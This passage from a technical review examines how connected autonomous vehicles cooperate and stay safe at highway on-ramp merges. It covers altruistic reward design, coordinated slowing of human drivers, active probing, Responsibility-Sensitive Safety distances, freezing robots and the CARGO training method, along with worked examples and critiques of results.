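Chen and colleagues average the rewards of two neighbouring CAVs, which weights both equally and corresponds to an angle of 45°. In their simulator, a much smaller angle would have been enough to make CAV 2 yield. CAV 2 loses 0.15 reward for each step it slows down, and CAV 1 loses 4 for each step it is stuck at the end of the ramp. If one step of slowing saved CAV 1 one step of waiting, CAV 2 would yield at just over 2°.

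The designer chooses this angle for the CAV, whereas Bouton and colleagues' cooperation level describes a human driver. The angle also stays fixed, unlike the cooperation factor in *Trust-MARL*. Some researchers also apply social value orientation to human drivers. *Smart prediction-planning algorithm for connected and autonomous vehicle* (Rong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes drivers' orientation into account when training a prediction model.

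The formula adds up the other vehicles' rewards, so the total doesn't show which vehicles lose. For example, the gain of three could be a gain of four for CAV 1 and a loss of one for a human driver stuck behind CAV 2.

### Clearing a path for a merging driver

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, trained CAVs on a motorway to help another vehicle merge. They split altruism into two parts, "cooperation" towards other CAVs and "sympathy" towards human drivers:

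$$R = \lambda_E\, r_{\text{own}} + \lambda_C \sum r_{\text{CAVs}} + \lambda_S \sum r_{\text{humans}} .$$

The three weights $\lambda$ replace the single angle. The sympathy term includes a measure, such as speed, of how well each nearby human driver is doing, and gives less weight to drivers further away. It also adds a reward of 1 when a human-driven car on the ramp has merged.

The CAVs share sensor data by radio but not their actions or plans, so any coordination has to come from the reward. Each CAV chooses once per second from the same five kinds of action as in Chen and colleagues' system. During training, one CAV learns while the others keep their old policy, and then all of them receive the policy it learned.

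Toghi and colleagues arranged the traffic so that the merge would fail if only one CAV yielded. The rearmost CAV has to slow down to hold back the vehicles behind it, while the CAVs ahead of it speed up to open a gap.

| Vehicle on the ramp | Selfish CAVs | Cooperation only | Cooperation and sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV | Failed in more than half of attempts | Merged almost every time | Slightly safer still |
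| Human-driven | Failed in most attempts | Failed in most attempts | Merged in most attempts |

The middle column shows that CAVs learn to help only the vehicles their reward includes. With cooperation alone, they made room for another CAV but not for a human driver in the same position.

When Toghi and colleagues tested their trained CAVs with the widest range of starting positions, 4.8% of runs with the best network had a crash and 1.0% had a failed merge.

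The weight on sympathy affected how the CAVs helped. With a high weight, the rearmost CAV stayed slow and blocked the traffic behind it until the merging car was safely in. With a lower weight, it braked just long enough to slow the cars behind, then sped up and passed the merging car. The merge succeeded either way, but the CAV lost more distance when the weight was higher.

Toghi and colleagues found that all vehicles did best when the CAVs were between selfish and completely altruistic, and they argue that a very altruistic CAV may fail to learn basic driving. Bansal and colleagues' completely unselfish car had a similar problem, because its reward gave it no information about where to go.

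The test probably exaggerates how much altruism would help on a real ramp. The simulated humans follow the IDM and MOBIL, so they don't brake for a car that is still on the ramp, whereas some real drivers would let it in. The CAVs therefore have to provide all the help, in a merge designed to fail unless they work together.

### When drivers differ from those in training

Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, tested altruistic CAVs among three kinds of simulated driver. They adjusted the drivers' IDM and MOBIL settings and measured how often the resulting cars sped past others or changed lanes abruptly.

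| Setting | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired time gap | 0.5 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| Standstill distance | 1 m | 2 m | 6 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 7 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Hardest braking a lane change may force on the car behind | 12 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Politeness factor | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

The aggressive drivers are extreme. An acceleration of 7 m/s² takes a car from 0 to 100 km/h in four seconds. Few ordinary cars can brake at 12 m/s², so these drivers will cut in even when the car behind can't brake hard enough to avoid them.

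Each simulation has four CAVs and 18 human-driven vehicles, one of which has to merge or leave the motorway. If the predicted time to collision for a CAV's proposed action is too short, a safety check rules that action out and the CAV takes the best remaining one according to its policy. Valiente and colleagues chose this over always taking the safest action, which would make the CAVs too cautious.

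The table gives the share of runs with a crash when all four CAVs are altruistic, and when only one is altruistic and the others are selfish.

| Human drivers | All four altruistic | Only one altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.2% | 24.1% |
| Moderate | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| Conservative | 0% | 2.3% |

One altruistic CAV could not clear the way alone. That would be a problem on a real road, where neighbouring CAVs may come from manufacturers that chose different levels of altruism.

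Some of the crashes may have involved only human-driven cars, since a CAV's safety check can't stop one human from cutting in front of another. If so, part of the benefit comes from preventing collisions that happen only because of the extreme settings. In a separate comparison of all-altruistic and all-selfish CAVs, the benefit of altruism also grew as the human drivers became more aggressive.

The safety check and other changes to the design helped too. When Valiente and colleagues retrained the 2021 network in the same traffic, it crashed in 3.1% of runs with aggressive drivers, 2.6% with moderate ones and 0.3% with conservative ones.

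They then tested CAVs among drivers unlike those in training. CAVs trained with conservative drivers did worst when they met aggressive ones. These CAVs had learned to rely on the ample room that conservative drivers leave, and had never needed to slow the traffic themselves. Training with moderate drivers, or with a mix of all three kinds, produced policies that adapted much better. This fits Sunberg and Kochenderfer's advice to start with a wide range of possible drivers.

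The unfamiliar drivers still follow the IDM and MOBIL, and Valiente and colleagues acknowledge that their driver models don't come from real human data.

### Slowing down the car in front

In these systems, CAVs learn by trial and error that they can hold back traffic. *Cooperative Merging in Mixed Traffic Based on Strategic Influence* (Choi, Shin and Seo, 2025) describes a method that explicitly plans for CAVs to do this. The method relies on the fact that Driver B can ignore a car on the ramp but not a slower car directly ahead.

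A central coordinator monitors every vehicle within 200 m of the merge point and sends commands to the CAVs. It chooses the CAVs' arrival times to solve

$$\min_{T_i,\; i\in\mathcal{A}}\ \sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}} \left(T_i - T_i^{\text{des}}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of CAVs and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of all vehicles, including human-driven ones. $T_i$ is a vehicle's arrival time, and $T_i^{\text{des}}$ is when it would have arrived at the maximum speed of 30 m/s. Any two vehicles must reach the merge point at least 1.5 s apart. A second calculation then finds the acceleration that gets each CAV there on time with the least effort, by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}\int u^2\,dt$, where $u$ is the acceleration.

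The coordinator can't set the human drivers' arrival times, even though they affect the total. It initially assumes that each human driver will keep a constant speed but arrive at least 1.5 s after the car ahead. Delaying the car ahead therefore delays the human driver too, and the coordinator doesn't need to predict whether that driver is willing to yield.

The coordinator looks for a CAV with a human driver behind it and CAVs approaching on the other road. It calculates the total with no slowdown, then with that CAV held back until one CAV from the other road has gone ahead, then two, and so on. It picks the plan with the lowest total and repeats the calculation whenever another vehicle enters the 200 m zone.

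This would not work in the opening merge, because CAV 2 is behind Driver B. Suppose instead that a third CAV takes Driver A's place and another human, Driver C, follows Driver B. Without interference, CAV 3 would reach the merge point after 4 s, Driver B after 5.5 s and Driver C after 7 s. CAV 1 could arrive from the ramp after 4.5 s, but it needs 1.5 s on either side, and the gaps between these vehicles are only 1.5 s long.

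| | Arrival without slowdown | Delay | Arrival with slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV 1 | 8.5 s | 4 s | 4.5 s | 0 |
| CAV 3 | 4 s | 0 | 6 s | 2 s |
| Driver B | 5.5 s | 0 | 7.5 s | 2 s |
| Driver C | 7 s | 0 | 9 s | 2 s |
| Total delay | | 4 s | | 6 s |
| Sum of squared delays | | 16 | | 12 |

The coordinator chooses the slowdown because 12 is less than 16. CAV 1 enters ahead of CAV 3, so it doesn't have to pull in directly in front of a human driver. But the total delay rises from 4 s to 6 s, and the two human drivers bear 4 of those 6 seconds. Squaring the delays penalises one long wait more than several short ones, which protects each driver from a very long delay but can increase the total delay.

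Choi and colleagues first tested the method with four simulated vehicles. One CAV was on the main road, and another was on the ramp with two human drivers behind it. Without the slowdown, the main-road CAV had to wait for both human drivers. When the ramp CAV slowed down, it held them back and the main-road CAV went first. This reduced the average delay by 16% and the sum of all vehicles' squared accelerations by 65%.

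They then simulated groups of 20 vehicles, with 1,000 runs for each combination of traffic spacing and share of CAVs. They compared the new method with a static planner, which sets a CAV's arrival time once, when the car enters the zone. The new method reduced average delay the most, by 31%, when 70% of the vehicles were CAVs and the spacing was widest. At the three tighter spacings, it was better than the static planner only when CAVs made up more than 30% to 50% of the traffic. Its control cost was generally higher, meaning that vehicles accelerated and braked more.

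In one example, the last vehicle left the zone after 47.1 s with the static planner, 45.8 s with repeated planning alone, and 40.5 s when the planner also deliberately slowed a CAV. The slowdown accounted for 5.3 s of the 6.6 s saved.

The average delay includes human drivers, but Choi and colleagues don't report human drivers' delay separately. The 31% reduction could therefore mean that human drivers gained as much as the CAVs, or that the CAVs gained at human drivers' expense.

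The simulated humans also cannot change lanes, because each road has only one. On a motorway, Driver B could overtake CAV 3, and CAV 3 would have slowed down for nothing. Some drivers in Holley and colleagues' data changed lanes behind a merging car, and more might do so behind a car that slows for no visible reason. Choi and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest giving each driver a probability of changing lanes.

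### Making a move to see what happens

In Bouton and colleagues' system, a merging car may have to move forward before it can learn whether a driver will yield. *Active probing* means choosing a move partly for the information it will produce. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) combines active probing with a limit on risk.

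The car assigns probabilities to three intentions a human driver may have: aggressive, neutral and cooperative. Each intention can produce several patterns of movement. For example, a driver may yield by braking suddenly or by easing off. The car uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of both the intentions and the patterns.

The car measures its uncertainty about the three intentions by the entropy $H = -\sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability of intention $i$. Entropy is 1.10 when all three are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The car estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each possible action, and favours actions that leave less. (The printed formula for this preference has a minus sign that would favour more uncertainty, but the text describes the opposite.) A second term favours motion close to a target chosen in advance for each intention.

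To limit the risk, the car simulates 100 possible futures and averages the penalties of the worst five, a measure called conditional value at risk. Suppose three futures end in a crash with a penalty of 100 and the other 97 have no penalty. The average penalty is only 3, but the average of the worst five is 60. The car rejects an action if the worst-five average exceeds a fixed limit.

Chakravarty and colleagues illustrate the method with a five-step merge, which the table applies to CAV 1 and Driver B. The probabilities and Driver B's exact movements are invented, but the order of events and the changes in risk follow the paper.

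| Step | What happens | Likelihood if aggressive / neutral / cooperative | New belief | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAV 1 has no evidence yet | – | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | Moderate |
| 2 | CAV 1 edges over and Driver B closes the gap slightly | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | Rises |
| 3 | Driver B stops closing the gap | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.38 / 0.56 / 0.06 | Falls |
| 4 | Driver B slows down | 0.02 / 0.08 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.41 / 0.52 | Falls further |
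| 5 | Driver B keeps making room and CAV 1 completes the merge | 0.02 / 0.08 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.07 / 0.93 | Low |

At step 2, the probe makes the situation look more dangerous, and CAV 1 adjusts its motion to allow for an aggressive driver. If Driver B had kept closing the gap, CAV 1 could have dropped back before committing. By step 5, the entropy has fallen to 0.26.

The change between steps 2 and 4 has two possible explanations. Driver B may have been willing to yield all along, in which case the first reading was misleading, or CAV 1's move may have persuaded Driver B to yield. Chakravarty and colleagues describe the second, but their Bayesian update can't distinguish between the two explanations because it has no term for a driver changing their mind.

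Probing can therefore influence the human driver's behavior as well as reveal it. In another example, two cars reach an intersection at the same time and neither has right of way. The self-driving car edges forward, and the human interprets this as a commitment to go first and yields. The car learns that the human will yield, but only after acting as if it were going anyway.

They compared their planner with three others in 500 simulated merges each. The gap is the distance to surrounding vehicles.

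| Planner | Successful merges | Time to merge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakravarty and colleagues | 96% | 2.0 s | 7.6 m |
| Probing with several predicted movements | 92% | 5.3 s | 8.1 m |
| Limits on risk, no probing | 87% | 4.7 s | 9.8 m |
| Probing with a simpler belief | 82% | 6.8 s | 9.5 m |

Success rates of 96% and 92% correspond to 20 and 40 failures, a difference that would occur by chance less than one time in 50. But the results don't show that probing caused the improvement. One of the planners that probes did worse than the one that doesn't, and Chakravarty and colleagues did not test their own planner with probing switched off.

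The simulated drivers also make probing easier than it would be on a road, because they react predictably, following a model adapted from one by Siebinga and colleagues. A real driver might not notice a small move, or might speed up out of annoyance.

Speed is another limitation. The merging car starts at 7 to 10 m/s, but at 25 m/s, two seconds of probing and merging would use half of CAV 1's 100 m ramp. Chakravarty and colleagues report that the method can fail in dense, very fast traffic, where the car has little chance to probe usefully. It may then misjudge an aggressive driver and crash.

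### Delay and risk without consent

All three approaches can disadvantage people who never agreed to them. Drivers B and C each lose two seconds so that CAV 1 doesn't have to wait four seconds. They don't know that CAV 3 is slowing down on purpose, so they can't object. In probing, Driver B bears part of the risk, and the designer sets the limit on it. Chakravarty and colleagues describe this limit as keeping probes within "human risk tolerance", but the calculation doesn't include Driver B's own tolerance.

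Some of this research presents controlling human drivers as its aim. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) assumes that all human drivers are selfish, and concludes that CAVs must shape their behaviour when necessary to benefit the group. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, give an example in which two CAVs move into formation to slow one human driver so that another can reach an exit. The driver who is slowed is worse off and has no say in the decision.

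The main reply is that human drivers already influence one another. A driver who brakes to let a car in delays the drivers behind, and one who edges towards a gap is testing whether someone will yield. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, describes how drivers copy the cars around them and infer that a hidden pedestrian may be crossing when the cars beside them stop. A CAV can't avoid influencing people in traffic, since even waiting at the end of the ramp delays the drivers behind it.

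This is a good answer to the claim that influencing drivers is wrong in itself, but a less convincing defence of any particular way of sharing the burden. A driver who lets someone in makes one decision, but a coordinator could apply the same rule to thousands of merges a day. If that rule tends to favour CAVs, human drivers will repeatedly lose a little time. Repetition could also even out the delays, since the driver who waits today may be the one merging tomorrow, but only if the CAVs help human drivers as readily as they help one another. Toghi and colleagues' CAVs did so only when their reward included sympathy.

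Designers can limit the inconvenience to human drivers, which is the aim of the "courteous planning" mentioned in *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020). In the slowdown example, counting the human drivers' squared delays twice would raise the total from 12 to 20. That is more than 16, so the coordinator would leave CAV 1 to wait. Whether this is fairer is debatable, because CAV 1 may also have people in it.

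Deliberate slowing could also be dangerous if the drivers behind don't understand it. *Predicting people's driving personalities*, an article from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), describes cautious self-driving cars as frustrating and hard for other drivers to understand. It suggests this may be why most traffic incidents involving such cars had been impatient drivers hitting them from behind. A driver following CAV 3 couldn't tell whether it was slowing out of caution, as those cars were, or to control other drivers.

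### Whether drivers would exploit altruistic cars

If drivers learn that a CAV gives way whenever others would gain enough, they may try to get priority by creating a danger that the CAV can prevent by yielding. Suppose a CAV with an angle of 45° would lose 1 by yielding. A driver who approaches gently and could easily slow down gains only 0.5 if the CAV yields, so the CAV goes first. If the same driver speeds up and would have to brake hard if the CAV went first, the gain might rise to 3, and the CAV gives way.

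Valiente and colleagues argue that excessive caution leaves self-driving cars vulnerable to aggressive drivers, but they offer this as a reason for their approach and don't test it.

In their own results, the altruistic CAVs gave up the most speed among aggressive drivers, while among conservative drivers they learned to accelerate and gave up none. Considerate drivers therefore got less help from the CAVs. But the slow CAV also held back the aggressive drivers behind it, so those drivers didn't necessarily benefit from their aggression.

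The simulations can't show whether human drivers would learn to exploit CAVs, because the simulated drivers' settings are fixed. One who gets past a CAV by pushing in is no more likely to try it next time. Real people may adapt, and Toghi and colleagues note that drivers tend to behave differently around autonomous vehicles, which makes models based on human-only traffic less reliable.

Researchers could test this with Bouton and colleagues' alternating training. They would train simulated drivers to reach their destinations as quickly as possible among altruistic CAVs, then retrain the CAVs against those drivers, and repeat. If the drivers learned to push in more often as the CAVs' angle increased, designers could estimate how altruistic a CAV can be before drivers take too much advantage of it.

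## Safety limits when intentions are unknown

No design can guarantee that a CAV will never be in a collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway. One of them could steer into it whatever it does, and the only way to rule this out is to stay off the road. A CAV can still meet a weaker guarantee without knowing other drivers' intentions, by assuming limits on how hard they will brake or accelerate and keeping enough distance to cope with anything within those limits.

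### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, call their safety limits Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and if you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

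For two cars in the same lane, the first rule becomes a minimum distance:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\,v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r$, $v_f$ | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 25 m/s each |
| $\rho$ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| $a$ | Hardest acceleration by the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² |
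| $b_{\min}$ | Gentlest braking by the rear car afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| $b_{\max}$ | Hardest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² |
| $[\;]_+$ | Replaces a negative result with zero | – |

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term, the front car's braking distance, is subtracted because the front car travels that far before it stops. In the example, 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 gives about 58 m. Chen and colleagues' reward penalises a CAV for following too closely only when its headway is below 1.2 s, which is just 30 m at this speed. That distance would be enough if the rear car could always brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².

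If the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car may keep accelerating within its limit for the response time. It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions goes from one safe moment to the next. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room to stop, even if the front car brakes as hard as the formula allows for. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving machines, to prove that cars following this part of RSS do not collide. That proof covers movement along the road, but not sideways into another lane.

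### Merging under these rules

In RSS, two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both along the road and across it. While CAV 1 stays on the ramp, the sideways distance keeps it safe. If CAV 1 starts to move over when the distance along the road is too short, it has to stop moving over.

CAV 1 therefore needs 58 m between itself and Driver A before it merges. Driver B also needs a safe distance behind CAV 1, which is 78 m if we allow Driver B a response time of 1 s and keep the other values. With CAV 1's own length of 5 m, the gap has to be 141 m long, but the gap in the opening example is 45 m. Slower traffic doesn't solve the problem, because the same limits require a gap of about 20 m at 5 m/s, while the average gap in Bouton and colleagues' dense traffic was 7 to 11 m.

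These distances do not depend on whether Driver B wants to yield. RSS allows CAV 1 to enter even if Driver B then has to slow down, provided Driver B has room to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the stricter rule that a lane change must not affect anyone else, because a car that obeyed it would block traffic.

When a car's route is unknown, RSS also requires a response that is safe for every route the car might take. CAV 1 therefore has to wait until Driver A has exited before using the space this frees, even if the exit is 99% likely.

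Messages could shorten the distances between CAVs. If CAV 1 instead merges behind Driver B, into a gap that CAV 2 opens, it needs 58 m on each side with the values in the table, or 121 m in total. If CAV 1 promises CAV 2 that it won't brake harder than 4 m/s², the distance between them falls to 19 m and the total to 82 m. CAV 1 can keep that promise as long as Driver B stays within the limits, because at 58 m behind Driver B it never needs to brake harder. The distance between Driver B and CAV 1 stays at 58 m because Driver B can't make such a promise.

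### The freezing robot problem

Rules like these can leave CAV 1 with no permitted merge. This is the freezing robot problem, which appeared as deadlocks in Bouton and colleagues' tests. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described it in 2010 for robots moving through crowds. The robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists (Trautman, 2013, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*).

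On a short ramp, a CAV must decide almost immediately whether to stop. A CAV at 25 m/s that accelerates for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 97 m to stop. On a 100 m ramp, that leaves 3 m, or about a tenth of a second, before it has to start responding, unless a safe gap is already there. Stopping also makes the merge harder, because Driver B would have to be 117 m behind a stationary CAV 1, up from 78 m, and CAV 1 would need 12.5 s to get back to 25 m/s at 2 m/s².

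Better predictions of each driver are not enough to solve this problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes part of the problem to cautious predictions that together block every path, but notes that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions if its planner has no model of cooperation. Suppose CAV 1 could predict exactly how Driver B would drive if the ramp were empty, holding 25 m/s at 45 m behind Driver A. CAV 1 would still find no usable gap unless its planner accounted for how Driver B would respond to CAV 1. In Mustafa and colleagues' simulated merges, the planner that ignored this response was more than three seconds slower than the one that included it.

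A planner that is prone to freezing can also be unsafe. Trautman tested robots over 488 runs in a busy university dining hall. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner with one. It sometimes took long evasive paths, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. The factor of three may not carry over to roads, because drivers at 25 m/s can't move aside as quickly as pedestrians.

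Robots can also perform poorly before they stop completely. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, cite experiments in which performance became three times worse at crowd densities below the one where robots froze. Their traffic example is a self-driving car creeping across an intersection. They attribute the problem to robots misjudging how willing people are to make room, especially by assuming that this willingness stays constant during the encounter. Bouton and colleagues make the same assumption when they use a fixed cooperation level. Sun and colleagues support their explanation with only one case, a robot and a pedestrian passing through a doorway, so it is plausible but not established.

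### What relaxing the limits costs

CAV 1 could merge more often if it assumed that Driver A would brake more gently. All other values in the table are the same as in the example.

| Hardest braking CAV 1 expects from Driver A | Safe distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 19 m |
| 6 m/s² | 45 m |
| 8 m/s² | 58 m |
| 10 m/s² | 66 m |
| Instant stop | 97 m |

Suppose CAV 1 chooses the first row and follows at 19 m, and Driver A then brakes at 8 m/s². If CAV 1 responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the formula allows, it hits Driver A after 2.5 s with a closing speed of 13 m/s (47 km/h). On a dry road, CAV 1 could probably avoid the collision by also braking at 8 m/s². The shorter distance therefore leaves CAV 1 without the margin it would need on a wet road or with worn brakes.

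Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of limits as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. High limits cover more of what drivers do, but make the car so defensive that it disrupts traffic. Since no car can measure how hard the one in front can brake, they argue that regulators should set the limits.

So far there is more agreement on which limits a designer must set than on their values. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering standards body IEEE (2022), lists the assumptions about other road users that designers of self-driving systems have to consider in a set of common situations. For a car driving between two others, these include how hard the car behind may accelerate, how gently it may brake and how long it may take to respond, according to IEEE's overview of the standard (2022). The overview gives these limits as symbols, without values. IEEE found only two related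 values in regulations: a UN rule on automated lane keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule lets a self-driving car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². With the German figure, CAV 1 would have to stay 66 m behind Driver A.

The standard covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Taken literally, this includes looking at a phone for three seconds while driving, which happens at a measurable rate. If Driver B's response time were 3 s instead of 1 s, the distance behind CAV 1 would rise from 78 m to 165 m, and hardly any merge in busy traffic would be possible. Designers therefore have to leave out some behaviour that certainly happens, and the definition doesn't specify how rare behaviour must be before they can leave it out.

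A second document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing values and updating them as a situation develops. An amendment to the original standard adds lane changes, and IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists it as an approved draft. The IEEE working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators attend only occasionally as observers. The group excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard and states that following it doesn't guarantee a safe system.

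### Choosing only among safe manoeuvres

A learning system can work within worst-case limits that it cannot change. *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Ren and Lauer, 2021) describes a merging car that combines a conventional planner with a learned policy. The planner checks safety, and the policy only chooses how the car should wait.

Every 0.1 s, the planner checks whether the car could go first in the worst case. It assumes that the nearest vehicle approaching the merge area accelerates at 4 m/s² up to 15 m/s, and that the nearest vehicle past the merge area brakes at 4 m/s² to a stop. The car goes first if and only if it can clear the area at least 0.5 s before the approaching vehicle could arrive and can stop 0.5 m behind the vehicle ahead.

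Otherwise it has to give way, and every 0.6 s the policy picks one of three manoeuvres:

- *Progressive* keeps the speed up for as long as possible, in case a gap opens.
- *Defensive* slows down comfortably towards a stop.
- *Cooperative* holds a steady speed and puts off the decision.

All three ensure the car can stop before the merge area, so a bad choice can waste time or cause harsh braking but can't break the safety rule.

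This arrangement lets the autonomous car benefit from a driver who yields without assuming that the driver will keep yielding. Suppose an approaching car is 40 m away at 8 m/s. In the worst case, it arrives after 3.1 s. If its driver has slowed to 2 m/s at the same distance, the earliest possible arrival is after 4.1 s. The planner gains this extra second from the approaching car's current speed alone.

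In the simulation, cooperative drivers try to stop when the merging car gets close, while the others are distracted and don't react to it. The policy's input doesn't label drivers as cooperative or distracted, but it includes the last 2.4 s of every vehicle's movements. With only 0.1 s of history, the average crossing time rose from 14.1 to 15.9 s and the ride was much rougher.

Kamran and colleagues compared the policy with simpler ways of choosing among the give-way manoeuvres, and with a neutral planner that penalises all sudden changes in acceleration equally. The table gives results for traffic averaging 15 m/s. Discomfort measures how abruptly the car's acceleration changed, and lower is better.

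| Method | Time, 30% cooperative | Discomfort | Time, 70% cooperative | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 13.2 s | 0.9 | 9.7 s | 1.1 |
| Neutral | 14.1 s | 1.4 | 11.7 s | 2.2 |
| Always defensive | 14.4 s | 7.4 | 11.7 s | 3.7 |
| Always progressive | 11.4 s | 31.7 | 9.5 s | 28.9 |
| Random choice | 11.2 s | 21.2 | 8.2 s | 19.9 |

The learned policy was the smoothest, and it gained more time than the neutral planner when more drivers cooperated. It had no collisions in any test, but Kamran and colleagues describe every method in the comparison as safe because all of them share the planner's checks, which apply even when the car picks a manoeuvre at random. Learning made the merge faster or more comfortable, but not safer.

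The simulated drivers also didn't stay within the planner's limits. They could brake at up to 10 m/s², while the planner allowed for only 4 m/s². In the fastest traffic, their desired speeds were spread around 15 m/s, the planner's assumed maximum, so about half of them wanted to drive faster than that. A car 60 m away arrives after 4 s at 15 m/s but after about 3.5 s at 17 m/s, which uses up nearly all of the 0.5 s margin. The absence of collisions is therefore encouraging, but the worst-case argument doesn't fully explain it.

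The method suits an urban junction better than CAV 1's ramp because its fallback is to stop before the merge area, and stopping from 25 m/s takes most of the 100 m.

### CARGO: responsibility for avoidable risk

During training, *CARGO*, from November 2026, estimates how much avoidable danger each CAV creates and adjusts the policies of the CAVs that create the most. It has no fixed worst case. On the road, the CAVs would run only the finished policy, with no risk model and no module to check their actions, unlike Chen and colleagues' system, which has a safety supervisor.

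The method uses two definitions. CAV's *causal contribution* is how far its action leads other CAVs to do things that help or harm the team, and a helpful contribution earns extra reward. Its *causal responsibility* is the risk it creates for itself or other CAVs that a safer action would have avoided. Training repeats these steps:

1. A network estimates how strongly each CAV's action affects what each other CAV does next. The system keeps a link between two CAVs only if it is confident that the effect is real.
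2. For every action a CAV could have taken, a generative model produces eight possible futures, each five steps long. The system scores them for collisions and short times to collision, and averages the worst two. This average is the *tail risk* $\rho$.
3. The system builds a safer version of the CAV's current policy by making each action less likely the higher its tail risk.
4. It compares the action the CAV took with this safer policy to calculate the CAV's responsibility.
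5. It proposes a policy update that should increase the reward. If the estimated safety cost is too high for any CAV, it looks for a similar update that meets the cost limit and reduces risk most for the CAVs with the most responsibility. If it can't find one, it first drops the responsibility requirement, and then keeps the old policy if that fails too.

The responsibility of CAV $k$ is the average over a run of

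$$\sum_j p_{kj}\Big[\rho_{kj}(a_k) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^{\diamond}}\,\rho_{kj}(a)\Big]_+ ,$$

where $\rho_{kj}(a)$ is the tail risk for CAV $j$ if CAV $k$ takes action $a$, $a_k$ is the action it took, and $\pi^{\diamond}$ is the safer policy. The weight $p_{kj}$ is 1 for the CAV's own risk and reflects the strength of the evidence for a link with each other CAV.

Suppose CAV 1 can merge now, with a tail risk of 3, or slow down, with a tail risk of 1, and its current policy picks each action half the time. With the study's settings, the safer policy slows down 88% of the time and has an average risk of 1.24. If CAV 1 merges, its responsibility for that step is 3 − 1.24 = 1.76. If it slows down, its responsibility is zero. Its responsibility would also be zero if both actions had a risk of 3, because it would have no safer option.

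The sum includes only CAVs. If CAV 1 makes Driver B brake and the car behind hits Driver B, that crash adds to CAV 1's responsibility only if it also endangers a CAV.

The tests use a modified version of the simulator that Chen and colleagues adapted, with the same human driver models. The densest setting has four or five CAVs and as many human-driven vehicles. The tests compare the method with seven others, including two (SCIC and Causality Aware) that also estimate cause and effect between agents. Each rate is a share of 300 runs. A run succeeds if nobody crashes and every vehicle that started on the ramp merges.

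| Method | Success | Crash | Neither | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CARGO* | 31.0% | 4.7% | 64.3% | 22.0 m/s |
| MPC | 18.7% | 45.0% | 36.3% | 21.8 m/s |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 18.0% | 10.7% | 71.3% | 21.1 m/s |
| *MAPPO-PIS* | 15.3% | 41.7% | 43.0% | 20.2 m/s |
| Causality Aware | 12.7% | 33.3% | 54.0% | 17.1 m/s |
| SCIC | 12.3% | 39.3% | 48.3% | 19.0 m/s |
| MAPPO | 12.3% | 11.0% | 76.7% | 18.7 m/s |
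| MAACKTR | 11.3% | 73.0% | 15.7% | 20.3 m/s |

*CARGO* had 14 crashes and Chen and colleagues' system had 32, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. In light traffic, they had six and seven crashes, respectively, which is no real difference.

In nearly two thirds of *CARGO*'s dense runs, no vehicles crashed but some failed to merge. The average speed of 22 m/s suggests that most vehicles kept moving rather than freezing. Some of the vehicles left on the ramp may have been human-driven, because MOBIL drivers don't react to the end of the lane. *CARGO* doesn't report which vehicles failed to merge, so its success rate is a poor measure of how well the CAVs merge.

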